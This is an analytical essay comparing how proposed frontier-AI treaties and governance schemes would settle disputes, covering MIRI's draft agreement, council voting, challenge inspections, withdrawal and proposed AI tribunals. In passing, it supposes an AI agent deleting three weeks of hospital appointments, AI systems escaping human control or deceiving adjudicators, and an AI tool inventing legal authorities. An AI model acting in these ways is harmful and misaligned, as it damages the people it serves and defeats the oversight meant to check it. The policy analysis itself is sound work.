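An advisory opinion would clarify what existing law requires of governments. A treaty on frontier AI could go further by setting its own limits, creating a complaints procedure and establishing a body to decide whether a member has broken the rules. The treaty texts so far cover limits in much more detail than disputes. They leave disputes to negotiation or to a council of states, where the accused government may have a vote.

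### How a complaint works in the superintelligence draft

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains fifteen draft articles and a commentary. Scher and colleagues offer it as an example for negotiators and accept that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like it.

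Parties would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval in advance. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared and monitored site.

An Executive Council governs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body collects declarations and coordinates monitoring. The council appoints the technical body's Director-General, can recall that person at any time, and pays the regular budget.

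Article XI sets out the dispute procedure:

1. Any party may notify another of a concern, such as a possible breach. It informs the Director-General and the council at the same time.
2. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days.
3. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining party may ask the council to help adjudicate. It may also request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The council can order documents from the technical body and hold closed technical sessions.
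4. If the council determines that a party broke the agreement, it may require extra monitoring, make the party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which can include military strikes.

This procedure would be easier for a claimant in some ways than a case at the ICJ. Every party accepts the procedure by joining the treaty, and any party can refer a dispute without showing that it suffered harm. Each party also promises not to permit any training run above the limit within its jurisdiction, so Norland would not have to prove that Estria controlled the company responsible. Norland also would not have to prove what the company intended, because Article II treats unauthorised development beyond the training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence.

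The deadlines apply only to the accused party's replies, however. The council can take as long as it likes to rule.

### When one council member accuses the other

Suppose an engineer tells Chinese officials about a warehouse in Nevada that the United States has not declared. It contains chips equivalent to 1,000 H100s, and a company began a training run there on the morning of 1 March. By Scher and colleagues' figures, this cluster would reach the 10²⁴ limit in 11.7 days, on 12 March.

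China notifies the United States the same morning. The United States must acknowledge the notice by the evening of 2 March and clarify by 6 March. It replies that the warehouse holds ordinary cloud servers, and China asks for a challenge inspection. With 10,000 chips, the company would have passed the limit in 1.2 days, before the acknowledgement was due.

Article X requires the council to approve a challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States can block one. If it agreed to the inspection, it would have to open the warehouse within 24 hours, and officials from another party could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving. But both governments would first have to approve the inspectors.

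It is less clear whether the United States could also block a finding that it broke the agreement. Article XI has no voting rule. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions but does not define "proactive". If the word covers any decision to act, the United States could block the finding. But it may cover only changes of policy, since the article's next sentence says that without consensus "the proposed changes are not adopted". A finding would then not require consensus under Article III, but the draft would not specify how the council makes one, and China would not have a majority because it holds only one of the two votes.

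Neither Article III nor any other article requires an accused member to step aside. International law offers some support for reading such a rule into the text. In 1925 the League of Nations Council had to settle the border between Turkey and Iraq, which the United Kingdom then administered. The Permanent Court of International Justice advised that the Council's decision had to be unanimous but that the votes of Turkey and the United Kingdom did not count, because nobody may judge their own case.

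That principle would not work for a council of two. If the United States stepped aside, China alone would decide an accusation it had made, and if both stepped aside, nobody would be left to decide. The draft lets the council add members, and the council would need to add several before it could judge a dispute between the United States and China.

Other parties have less protection. If the United States accused Norland, Norland would have no vote and would have to admit inspectors if the council called for a visit. China could still block the inspection as a favour to Norland. If Norland accused the United States, either council member could stop the inspection.

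China would have some leverage without a ruling. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve in writing every run between the two thresholds, so China could hold up declared American projects until it got an answer about the warehouse. The technical body must also give both governments all the information it collects. In an emergency the Director-General can tighten the training limits for thirty days, but the tighter limits would apply to everyone and would not settle who broke the rules.

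### Force first, review later

Under Article XII, a party may take protective actions when it has credible evidence that a state or another actor is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The party may sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party must publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping it. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

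A party does not have to wait for a ruling under Article XI before acting. Except in emergencies, it should first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. This list is open-ended but does not include the agreement's own dispute procedure. The council reviews the action afterwards. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same measures as for any other breach.

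In the Nevada case, China would gain little by waiting, because the United States could prevent a ruling and the run would pass the limit within days. If China disabled the warehouse with a cyberattack, it could also prevent the council from condemning China. The council might then never determine whether either government had broken the agreement. China would mainly fear American retaliation, since the United States would deny that the attack met Article XII's requirements and no one could settle the dispute.

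Norland would have more reason to wait, because it could not vote on the review of its own action. A council recommendation would also give it political cover. But if findings require consensus, Norland would need only one ally on the council to block a finding against it.

Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for rulings, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They prefer to write the use of force into the text because they expect clear threats to deter cheating and explicit conditions to limit abuse. Limiting abuse this way depends on a reviewer that can rule against the state that used force, and the draft provides no reviewer that can rule against the United States or China.

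Article XII also authorises action against states that never joined. Those states could not bring a complaint under Article XI, which is open only to parties, but they would keep their rights under the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties. The draft relies on the Charter's right of self-defence, but that right refers to an armed attack, and many governments reject the use of force against a threat that is still developing. A state whose data centre was bombed might therefore have a strong legal claim, but it would still need a court whose jurisdiction the attacker had accepted.

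### What developers and affected people can do

A developer cannot file a complaint under the draft. If an Estrian company wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP and the Chinese inspector withheld approval, the company could not appeal. It could ask Estria to raise the matter under Article XI, but the complaint would go to a council that includes China. By contrast, a seabed mining company that the International Seabed Authority turned down could take its case to judges.

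Researchers and organisations can ask a division of the technical body to clarify or change which research the agreement restricts. The division does not have to agree, and the council members can veto any change.

Whistleblowers have more protection. Employees, contractors, suppliers and others who report violations in good faith can use confidential channels, and parties must protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum. Mistreating a whistleblower is a breach that goes to the council. But the whistleblower cannot start the case, and a government with a seat on the council could probably block a finding against itself.

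The Norland patient would get nothing from this agreement, which restricts training, chips and research and provides no compensation for harm. If the Estrian developer had trained its agent within the limits, the agent's deletion of three weeks of hospital appointments would not put Estria in breach, so Norland would have no grounds for complaint either.

### Two treaties that rely on negotiation

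*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same 10²⁴ limit two years earlier, but without a council. Article XII of the draft requires states in a dispute to consult each other and settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. It refers to Article 33 of the UN Charter, which lists arbitration and courts among those means, but each state can refuse any option except talks.

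Miotti's draft treaty leaves enforcement to later talks. The parties promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency and to hold a conference in Geneva at least once a year. They must also report anyone suspected of developing highly dangerous AI to the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. The treaty would take effect after two ratifications, so it could start quickly, but it might be that neither ratifying state has a frontier developer.

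Governments have gone further with the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 29 tells parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of all the parties. The Conference would interpret the convention and monitor how parties apply it, but it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. People harmed by an AI system would have to rely on remedies in national law.

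The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which counts toward the five but not the three because the EU is not a member state. In October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed no other ratifications. It listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan but not China.

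Portfolio cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that signing lets governments show support for a binding treaty before most of it binds them. Signatories must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

Even in force, the convention would not bind every party to the same rules on developers. A party can apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address the risks by other means. Norway has chosen to apply them directly, while Ukraine has declared that it will take other appropriate measures. A state would have to check which option another state had chosen before complaining about its treatment of a developer.

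### The chemical weapons and nuclear test models

Scher and colleagues based their dispute procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Article IX gives a party ten days to answer another party's request for clarification. In October 2021, 45 states used this procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the deadline, largely with questions of its own. A government can therefore meet the deadline without explaining much, and a five-day deadline would not change that.

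The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on challenge inspections is very different from the one in MIRI's draft. Any party can request an inspection, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote. The test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, requires a majority to vote in favour of an inspection.

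| Agreement | Council members | What happens to an inspection request | Can the accused block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 41 | It goes ahead unless at least 31 members vote against it | No, and it cannot vote |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | 51 | It goes ahead if at least 30 members vote for it | No |
| MIRI draft | 2 at first | It goes ahead if every member agrees | Yes, if it is on the council |

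Scher and colleagues cite the chemical weapons rule as precedent for challenge inspections, but their voting rule reverses it. The Nevada inspection would almost certainly have gone ahead under the chemical weapons rule. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so that rule has not been tested. A government that asked for one and found nothing would embarrass itself and might face a similar request in return.

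Under Article XII of the convention, the conference of all the parties can suspend a member's rights, recommend collective measures and, in grave cases, bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. In April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons, including nerve agents. Russia opposed the decision but had no veto. The penalty was mild, as Syria lost its vote in the conference and the right to hold office.

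Article XIV, reprinted by Lewik, covers ordinary disagreements about the convention. The states concerned must consult and may go to the ICJ only by mutual consent. The council can offer to mediate or recommend a time limit. With the General Assembly's authorisation, the council or the conference can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion. MIRI's Article XI omits the ICJ, though two parties could still agree separately to take a dispute there.

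Article VI of the test-ban treaty is almost identical. The council and the conference may help with a dispute but cannot impose a resolution, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*. A dispute between the treaty's organisation and a member could not go to the ICJ even if both agreed, because only states can be parties there.

Both treaties keep these dispute articles separate from their inspection rules, so a suspected state cannot delay inspectors by proposing talks or a court case. An AI treaty would need the same protection, especially if a training run could finish in a few days.

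### The US–Soviet and US–Russian commissions

A council made up of the United States and China would more closely resemble the commissions that American and Soviet officials created for their arms control treaties. The first, the Standing Consultative Commission, dealt with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a related agreement on offensive missiles. Its two delegations met at least twice a year, usually in Geneva, and kept their discussions secret unless both sides agreed to publish them. Either government could raise a suspicion, and the other would explain its conduct or offer to change its practice. Because the commission took no votes and had no outside members, it could record an agreement but could not find either government in breach.

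This worked for some technical complaints. In the 1970s the United States put shelters over missile silos while it worked on them. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters interfered with satellite monitoring, and the United States later made them smaller without admitting a violation. Giving way was easier because neither government had to lose in public.

More serious accusations lasted for years. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. The commission could not settle the matter, and the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation only in 1989, after relations had improved.

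Later commissions also depended on political relations. One met in 2016 and 2017 to discuss an American accusation that Russia had built a cruise missile banned by treaty. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The commission for New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, stopped meeting after October 2021. Russia postponed a planned meeting in 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in 2023. The treaty has since expired.

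The United States and China could use a similar commission to agree on how to count chips or what an inspector may copy. But a prohibited training run might leave little to see from outside the building, unlike the Krasnoyarsk radar, which American satellites could photograph for as long as it stood. Each side would therefore depend more on records that the other controlled.

### The case for and against a council

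A council can begin work within days of a complaint and has technical staff to advise it. The ICJ took seven years to decide The Gambia's case. Even an urgent hearing at the Court usually takes weeks, and by then a training run may be over and the developer may have copied the model elsewhere.

Complaints about AI will often involve information that governments want to keep secret. To prove its case in Nevada, China might have to reveal how its intelligence service recruited the engineer, while the United States might have to show its training code to a rival. MIRI's draft provides for closed sessions and requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. A court can also examine evidence in private, but it normally has to publish its reasons.

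The strongest argument for a council is that the United States and China might accept it, whereas both have resisted courts that could rule against them. Scher and colleagues gave the two governments control of their proposed council because no agreement to halt superintelligence can work without them, and kept its membership small so that it could act quickly.

Besides vetoing rulings, the two governments can approve inspections, choose the head of the technical body and pay for its work. They could agree to overlook each other's breaches, or trade a finding against an ally for a concession on something else. Since the council does not have to give reasons, other states might never learn why it dropped a case.

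By joining, those other states would also accept future amendments in advance. Under Article XIV of the draft, an amendment takes effect once the council members agree to it, even if every other party objects. The United States and China could therefore change the dispute procedure or make its remedies harsher during a dispute with Norland, and Norland could be sure of avoiding those changes only by leaving the treaty.

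A larger council with the chemical weapons voting rule would remove the worst of these problems. The clause could read: "A challenge inspection shall proceed unless three quarters of the council, excluding the accusing and accused parties, vote against it within 12 hours." The United States and China might object to smaller states deciding who enters their data centres, but both have accepted a very similar rule for chemical weapons. However, the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and presidents would probably want the same power over frontier AI inspections.

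### How a state could leave an AI agreement

A government that expects to lose a dispute may leave the agreement, and governments that stay may disagree about when the limits should end. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that work on AI treaties has neglected these issues. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies what conditions would end the whole treaty, and most of their exit provisions cover a single state leaving early.

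Finke recommends a five-year limit on computing power. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These would cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes human control. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

| Text | Duration | Notice a state must give to leave |
|---|---|---|
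| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | 12 months, during which it must give up or disable its large chip clusters |
| Miotti | No end date | 6 months, with a statement of its reasons |
| Finke | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | 4 months |

Finke based the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement started building one. That is reasonable, but a short notice period also helps a state that wants to avoid a ruling, because it could leave within four months of a complaint, before most courts would have held a hearing. MIRI's 12 months would give a council more time, though a state that left to build superintelligence would probably not hand over its chips first. Scher and colleagues mention devices that would let the United States and China shut down each other's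 chips instead of relying on a legal remedy.

The texts also differ on what happens to the training limits when the parties disagree. Under MIRI's draft, the limits stay until the council changes them, so either the United States or China can keep them in place. Under Finke's proposal, they lapse after five years unless the parties agree to continue, so a government can end them by withholding its agreement. Snapback under the Iran deal worked more like MIRI's draft, with restrictions as the default.

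Finke considered letting a council of AI safety experts decide when it was safe to relax the limits. He expects governments to resist, because they may weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently from the experts. Companies would also have a financial reason to make it look as if the conditions for relaxing the limits had been met, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents to prove that AI was still dangerous. The parties would therefore need a way to settle disputes about the evidence, even if the final decision remained political.

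All three texts let a state leave because of extraordinary events. In MIRI's and Miotti's drafts, the departing state decides for itself whether such events have occurred. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has similar wording. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2003. Many parties still do not accept that the withdrawal was valid, and no court has ruled on the question. Finke leaves open what the parties should do about a withdrawal they consider improper.

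A state that leaves a treaty remains responsible under general treaty law for breaches it committed as a member. But Article XI of MIRI's draft treaty covers only complaints between parties, so it is unclear whether the council could finish a case after the accused state withdrew. Drafters could require a departing member to continue with pending cases until they end, as UNCITRAL's draft for an investment tribunal does.

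## Proposals for an AI tribunal or other adjudicator

A council of governments may be reluctant to rule against one of its own members, particularly if it has only two members, as in MIRI's draft. Some proposals for governing AI therefore include a separate adjudicator, which could be a court, an arbitral tribunal or a panel inside an agency. International lawyers returned to the subject in 2026, when Koh and Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that warnings from the heads of AI companies call for urgent legal efforts by governments. Three earlier proposals briefly describe what an adjudicator for AI might do.

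### An adjudicator that advises a council

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a treaty that would set out shared aims and principles, with separate protocols for the detailed duties. It proposes that governments begin with a protocol on risks to public safety.

That protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems posing negligible global risk would need no common rules. Systems in the second tier would need a licence that met common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop systems in the third tier, and nobody could develop those in the fourth until safeguards improved. A council would set the thresholds and decide on enforcement, a scientific commission would assess risks, and an agency would monitor compliance.

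The adjudicator would settle disputes between member states and hear cases from places that lack adequate law of their own, such as rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm. It would apply existing international law and any new legal frameworks the council adopted, then send its findings to the council and recommend remedies or penalties.

The power to take cases from places without adequate law is unusual because most international bodies expect an injured person to have tried the local courts first. Here, a gap in local law would be the reason for hearing the case. If Estria had no AI liability statute, the Norland hospital group might seem to qualify. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not say whether the group could file the case itself, whether the developer would have to answer it, or who would decide that Estria's law was inadequate. The developer would probably argue that ordinary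 negligence law was adequate.

Developers would also want to contest the tier in which officials placed a model, because a move from the second tier to the third would take the project away from the company. When scientists disagree about a risk, Cass-Beggs and colleagues recommend relying on the most conservative of the reasonable estimates. As a possible reference point, they mention that nuclear plants must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Suppose the council adopted that limit for licensed AI, and two teams put a model's annual risk of catastrophe at one in a million while a third put it at one in 1,000. The third estimate would take the model over the limit, so the developer would have to show that this estimate was unreasonable, not just that most experts disagreed with it. The adjudicator's listed functions do not include hearing such appeals.

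They also do not include claims against the joint laboratory, which would run the most dangerous systems that anyone was allowed to build. International organisations usually have immunity in national courts. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, about 10,000 people died, and American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN was immune. Victims of an accident at the laboratory could be in the same position unless the protocol let people bring claims against it.

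Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not say how a state would accept the adjudicator's authority. Ratifying the protocol could be enough, as joining is at the WTO, or each state might have to make a separate declaration, as under the UN climate convention, which they cite as an example of a framework convention. Only a handful of that convention's nearly 200 parties have agreed in advance to go to court or arbitration. The licence for second-tier systems would be an obvious place to require developers' consent.

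### Arbitration between an AI authority and companies

In 2023 students at Yale University drafted a plan for an Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA), a non-profit organisation that would regulate companies directly, without a treaty. An assembly of 1,170 people, six chosen by lot from each of 195 countries, would meet for two weeks to make the rules. Each rule would need the support of two thirds of the members. A committee of 25 would check whether companies complied and could fine those that did not.

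If a company kept breaking the rules, its dispute with the authority would go to arbitration. Each side would nominate one arbitrator, and those two would choose a third. The students prefer this to a permanent court because it costs less, companies already use it, and it avoids the suspicions of bias that the International Criminal Court has faced. They also rely on the New York Convention to make awards enforceable abroad.

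The arbitrators' decisions would bind companies "who submit to AIRA's jurisdiction", so the students recognise that a company must agree. But they also argue that arbitration would let the authority's rules apply equally in all countries, without any action by national legislators. The New York Convention would not achieve this, because it requires courts to enforce an award only when the parties had agreed in writing to arbitrate, and a court can refuse if they had no valid agreement. If the Estrian developer had never signed one, its assets would be safe from an award even in countries that belong to the convention. Companies that never sign are a bigger gap in the proposal than countries outside the convention, which the students discuss at some length.

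They expect companies to sign mainly for their reputations. Once one company accepted the rules, its rivals would look less trustworthy if they refused, and a company that followed outside rules could avoid blame for difficult ethical choices. These reasons might persuade a developer whose main customers are hospitals and banks, but probably not one that expects to be fined. ICANN could impose its domain-name policy because it controls something every website owner needs, but the authority would have no such leverage over developers.

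Even if a company signed, courts can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with their country's public policy, and they might be more suspicious of a fine from a private organisation than of ordinary damages. It is also unclear whether a company could contest its first fine, because the students describe arbitration as the step after repeated violations.

A Norland patient could not bring a case against a developer that broke the rules, even if organisers had picked her by lot to help write them. The arbitrators might also struggle to interpret a rule, because a different panel would hear each case and the assembly that wrote the rule would no longer be meeting.

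### Rulings that AI systems learn to predict

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes an adjudicator whose decisions would guide AI systems as well as settle disputes. Governments would list the protected negative rights in a convention. These are rights that protect people from interference, such as the rights to life and property. Courts and other bodies would decide whether an AI system's behaviour had violated them, and developers would train their systems to predict those decisions.

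Before acting, an AI system would estimate how likely its plan was to violate someone's rights and how serious the violation would be. It would drop any plan above a certain level of risk. An agent in the Norland booking system, for instance, might recognise that deleting appointments resembled conduct judges had already condemned, and stop or ask a person what to do.

Bajgar and Horenovsky would leave most claims against developers to national courts, or to EU courts in Europe. A case would reach the international level only if a state appeared to have broken the convention or failed to protect people properly. A specialised agency could monitor AI systems and have its own adjudication body. That body could decide whether someone's rights had been violated or a developer had taken too few precautions, and it could settle disputes between member states. States could also delegate some of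 their own decisions to it. Bajgar and Horenovsky think this would appeal to governments because AI systems operate across borders and judging them takes scarce expertise.

The hospital group would therefore sue the developer in a national court, while Norland could take Estria to the agency's adjudication body for poor supervision. If Estria had delegated its decisions about developers, the same body might be able to hear both claims. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would probably exclude an agent run by Estria's intelligence service.

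Consistency would matter more than in an ordinary court, because AI systems would be trained on the rulings. If two panels reached opposite conclusions about similar intrusions, the developer would have contradictory training examples. Judges would also need to decide enough cases for the systems to learn from. The European Court of Human Rights has given more than 60,000 judgments, but nearly all concern the conduct of governments. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect most training examples to come from private companies that specialise in safety. They suggest that the official adjudicators also give advice on uncertain questions before anyone is harmed.

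These proposals would let adjudicators revise a judgment years later, once its long-term effects were clearer or someone discovered that an AI system had deceived the adjudicators. Courts avoid this because people need to rely on final decisions. The ICJ, for example, can revise a judgment only if a decisive new fact comes to light, and never more than ten years after the judgment. An AI adjudicator could perhaps correct the lesson that systems learn from a case without reopening the question of who must pay.

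### Where the proposals leave consent

| | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | AIRA | Bajgar and Horenovsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may refer a case? | Not stated | Not stated; the only parties mentioned are the authority and the company | Not stated for the international body, though it would hear disputes between member states |
| Who can be the respondent? | Member states; not stated for cases from places without adequate law | AI companies that submit to the authority | Developers and operators, mainly in national courts; states before the international body |
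| What may the body decide? | Disputes about global AI risk and safety, and cases where local law is inadequate | Whether a company broke the assembly's rules | Whether an AI system violated negative rights, and whether anyone failed to prevent it |
| Where is consent given? | Not stated | By the company, voluntarily; the form is not stated | Partly by delegation from states; the form is not stated |
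| What follows a ruling? | The council receives recommended remedies or penalties; not stated whether it must follow them | Courts enforce the award under the New York Convention | National authorities enforce it; not stated whether the agency's rulings bind states |

Cass-Beggs and colleagues come closest to assuming that creating a body settles who must appear before it. They say the protocol should eventually apply to every country, but joining a treaty does not always mean agreeing to be sued under it.

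The AIRA plan wrongly treats a convention on enforcing awards as a substitute for an agreement to arbitrate. Bajgar and Horenovsky separate membership from consent more clearly, because a state could join their convention without delegating its decisions. They don't specify how a state would delegate those decisions or whether it could later revoke that delegation.

The same issue arises for the World AI Cooperation Organization, China's planned international body for AI. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog describes China as the first major power to formally propose such an institution, in July 2025, and argues that AI needs a dedicated organisation just as nuclear technology needed the IAEA. Under the IAEA's Statute, unsettled disputes about its meaning go to the ICJ unless the parties choose another method. A charter for an AI organisation could copy that clause, but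 China has usually opted out of such clauses, and this one would cover disagreements about the charter, not the hospital's losses.

Consent also does not ensure that the loser complies. Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, a column for the news site Semafor, notes that China dismissed the 2016 South China Sea award as "nothing but a scrap of paper". In July 2026 a Chinese coast guard ship fired water cannon at Philippine boats carrying fuel to fishermen. Browne doubts that China wants to share control of AI any more than it has shared the sea. The Philippines gained an authoritative statement of its rights, which other governments can cite. But an AI treaty that provided for a ruling and no means of enforcing it could similarly leave a small claimant with a ruling that the loser ignores.

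### Certifying states instead of suing developers

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would examine how well each state oversees its civilian AI industry and certify states that met minimum standards. It would not certify companies or individual models. To put pressure on uncertified states, participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from those states, and could also stop selling them specialised chips.

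Governments often avoid imposing sanctions that would hurt their own businesses. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A government that kept buying from a friendly country that lacks certification could then lose its own.

The scheme largely avoids the problem of consent. Norland does not need Estria's permission to close its market to Estrian AI, so Estria could lose trade without having joined the organisation or accepted a tribunal. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), one of the models for the proposal, works somewhat like this. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, which makes banks more cautious about dealing with them. Pakistan was on one of these lists from 2018 to 2022 and rewrote much of its financial crime law to get off it.

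If Estria and Norland used this scheme, the organisation's assessors would examine whether Estria had a competent regulator with enough power over developers, not whether the developer was liable for the hospital incident. The deleted appointments would be one piece of evidence. If the assessors withdrew Estria's certificate because they found that the regulator never tested agents before release, every Estrian developer would lose export sales, including those with good safety records. The hospital group would receive nothing unless it won a separate case in a national court. But Estria would have a strong reason to improve its supervision of the whole industry, which a damages award against one company might not give it.

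Several parties might want to object:

- Estria could ask the organisation to review its decision, if the founding treaty provided for a review. It could also challenge an importing state's ban at the WTO.
- Sudmark might have a certificate of its own but lose car exports because its manufacturers use Estrian AI. It could also complain at the WTO.
- An Estrian developer with a good record could ask its government to act, or challenge the ban in the importing country's courts if local law allowed.
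- Norland might think that the assessors had been too lenient and that Estria should never have had a certificate.

Trager and colleagues modelled their proposal on organisations that treat objections very differently. One, the FATF, has no founding treaty, and a country on one of its lists cannot appeal to a court. Another, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), was created by a treaty that lets a member take a dispute to ICAO's council and then appeal to the ICJ or to arbitration. A member with a stake in the dispute cannot vote on it. In May 2025 the council ruled for Australia and the Netherlands against Russia over the shooting down of Flight MH17, and Russia appealed to the ICJ. An AI organisation that copied ICAO's rules would give Estria a real opportunity to contest a certificate, if Estria had joined.

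A dispute about shrimp suggests how trade judges would approach such a system. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained at the WTO. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles could justify a trade restriction, but it ruled against the United States because of how officials had applied the ban. Countries had no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal. Officials had also turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets only because the boats came from uncertified countries. The United States revised its procedure. Malaysia challenged the new version, and the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001.

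An AI organisation should therefore give states a hearing, written reasons and a review, and perhaps let a careful developer in an uncertified state qualify on its own. That exception would be fairer, but someone outside the state would have to inspect the developer. Trager and colleagues prefer to leave inspections to national regulators, partly because governments could use an international inspectorate to gain access to a leading company's technology.

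If inspections are left to the state, Norland could show that Estria's regulator was incompetent only by using information about the developer that the regulator itself holds. The organisation's assessors would therefore have to be able to check a sample of the regulator's files, even if they never entered a laboratory. Trager and colleagues want a board made up of technical experts and representatives of civil society and of states with and without frontier developers. Board members should not review contested certificates, because some of them could represent the objecting state's competitors.

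### A specialised tribunal or existing courts

Many disputes about AI already have a forum. *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026) describes emerging cases over data centres, trade in computing power, technology investments and AI models. Anthropic alone has disclosed about $900 billion in future commitments to buy or lease computing power and infrastructure. If one of those deals fails, the contract will normally determine where the parties can sue. Turner also reports that the Chinese owner of a Dutch chipmaker has begun a treaty arbitration against the Netherlands. The owner appears to be Wingtech, which had threatened such a claim over Nexperia.

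A new tribunal would be more useful to claimants who have no contract with the developer and no treaty that covers their loss. Its supporters want consistent decisions, better protection for secret evidence and judges who understand the technology.

Judges who could understand a safety evaluation would depend less on the parties' experts. Europe's Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023, has engineers and scientists as judges alongside lawyers. Many of them work there part-time and also practise as patent attorneys, which creates possible conflicts of interest. The problem would be worse in frontier AI, where a few companies employ a large share of the people with relevant experience. A tribunal might have to choose between judges with recent knowledge and judges with no ties to a developer.

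Existing courts can also appoint experts. In Congo's case against Uganda, the ICJ appointed four to help assess Congo's losses. This works well for a defined question, such as whether a developer's records show that an agent could have escaped its restrictions, but less well if the judges do not know enough to ask the right question.

Consistency is a stronger argument, at least against arbitration. Ronald Lauder, an American investor, and his Dutch company CME brought separate treaty claims against the Czech Republic over the same television station. In September 2001 a tribunal in London rejected Lauder's claim for damages. Ten days later another in Stockholm found the state liable to CME, and eventually awarded the company about 270 million dollars plus interest. Separate panels could also disagree about whether a developer had tested an agent properly, leaving developers unsure how much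 testing was enough.

A permanent AI tribunal would reduce such disagreement, but it might also contradict other courts. In 1999 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided that an armed group's acts could count as a state's own if the state had "overall control" of the group. The ICJ rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007 and kept its stricter requirement of effective control. If an AI tribunal adopted a looser test for developers, it could hold a state responsible for a company's conduct when another court would not. It would help if the AI tribunal could ask the ICJ about general questions of international law, but governments would first have to create a legal route for such requests.

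Existing arbitration rules can protect evidence without a new court, at least when the parties have a contract. JAMS, an American arbitration provider, adopted rules for AI disputes in 2024, as Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In International Arbitration* notes. Under those rules, agreed or appointed experts can examine a company's models and training data in a secure environment that the company sets up, but cannot remove the material. A state tribunal could use the same method for test results and server logs.

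Government secrets are harder to handle. In its genocide case against Serbia, Bosnia had only censored versions of some Serbian defence council records, and the ICJ declined to order Serbia to produce the full texts. A specialised tribunal could employ staff with security clearance, but its founding treaty would still need to require states to hand over records or allow judges to draw conclusions against a state that refuses. The United States and China might resist such a clause as strongly as they resist international courts in general.

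The tribunal would also need rules on its own use of AI. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest using AI tools to help adjudicators predict long-term harm and detect deception by other systems, since human judges might not keep up. Mondaq reports that a Quebec court annulled an arbitral award in 2026 because the arbitrator had relied on authorities invented by an AI system. The court reasoned that the parties had chosen a person to decide, and that person could not delegate the decision to a machine. An AI tribunal's judges would have to check their tools' output, and they could hardly use a tool supplied by a developer whose case they were hearing.

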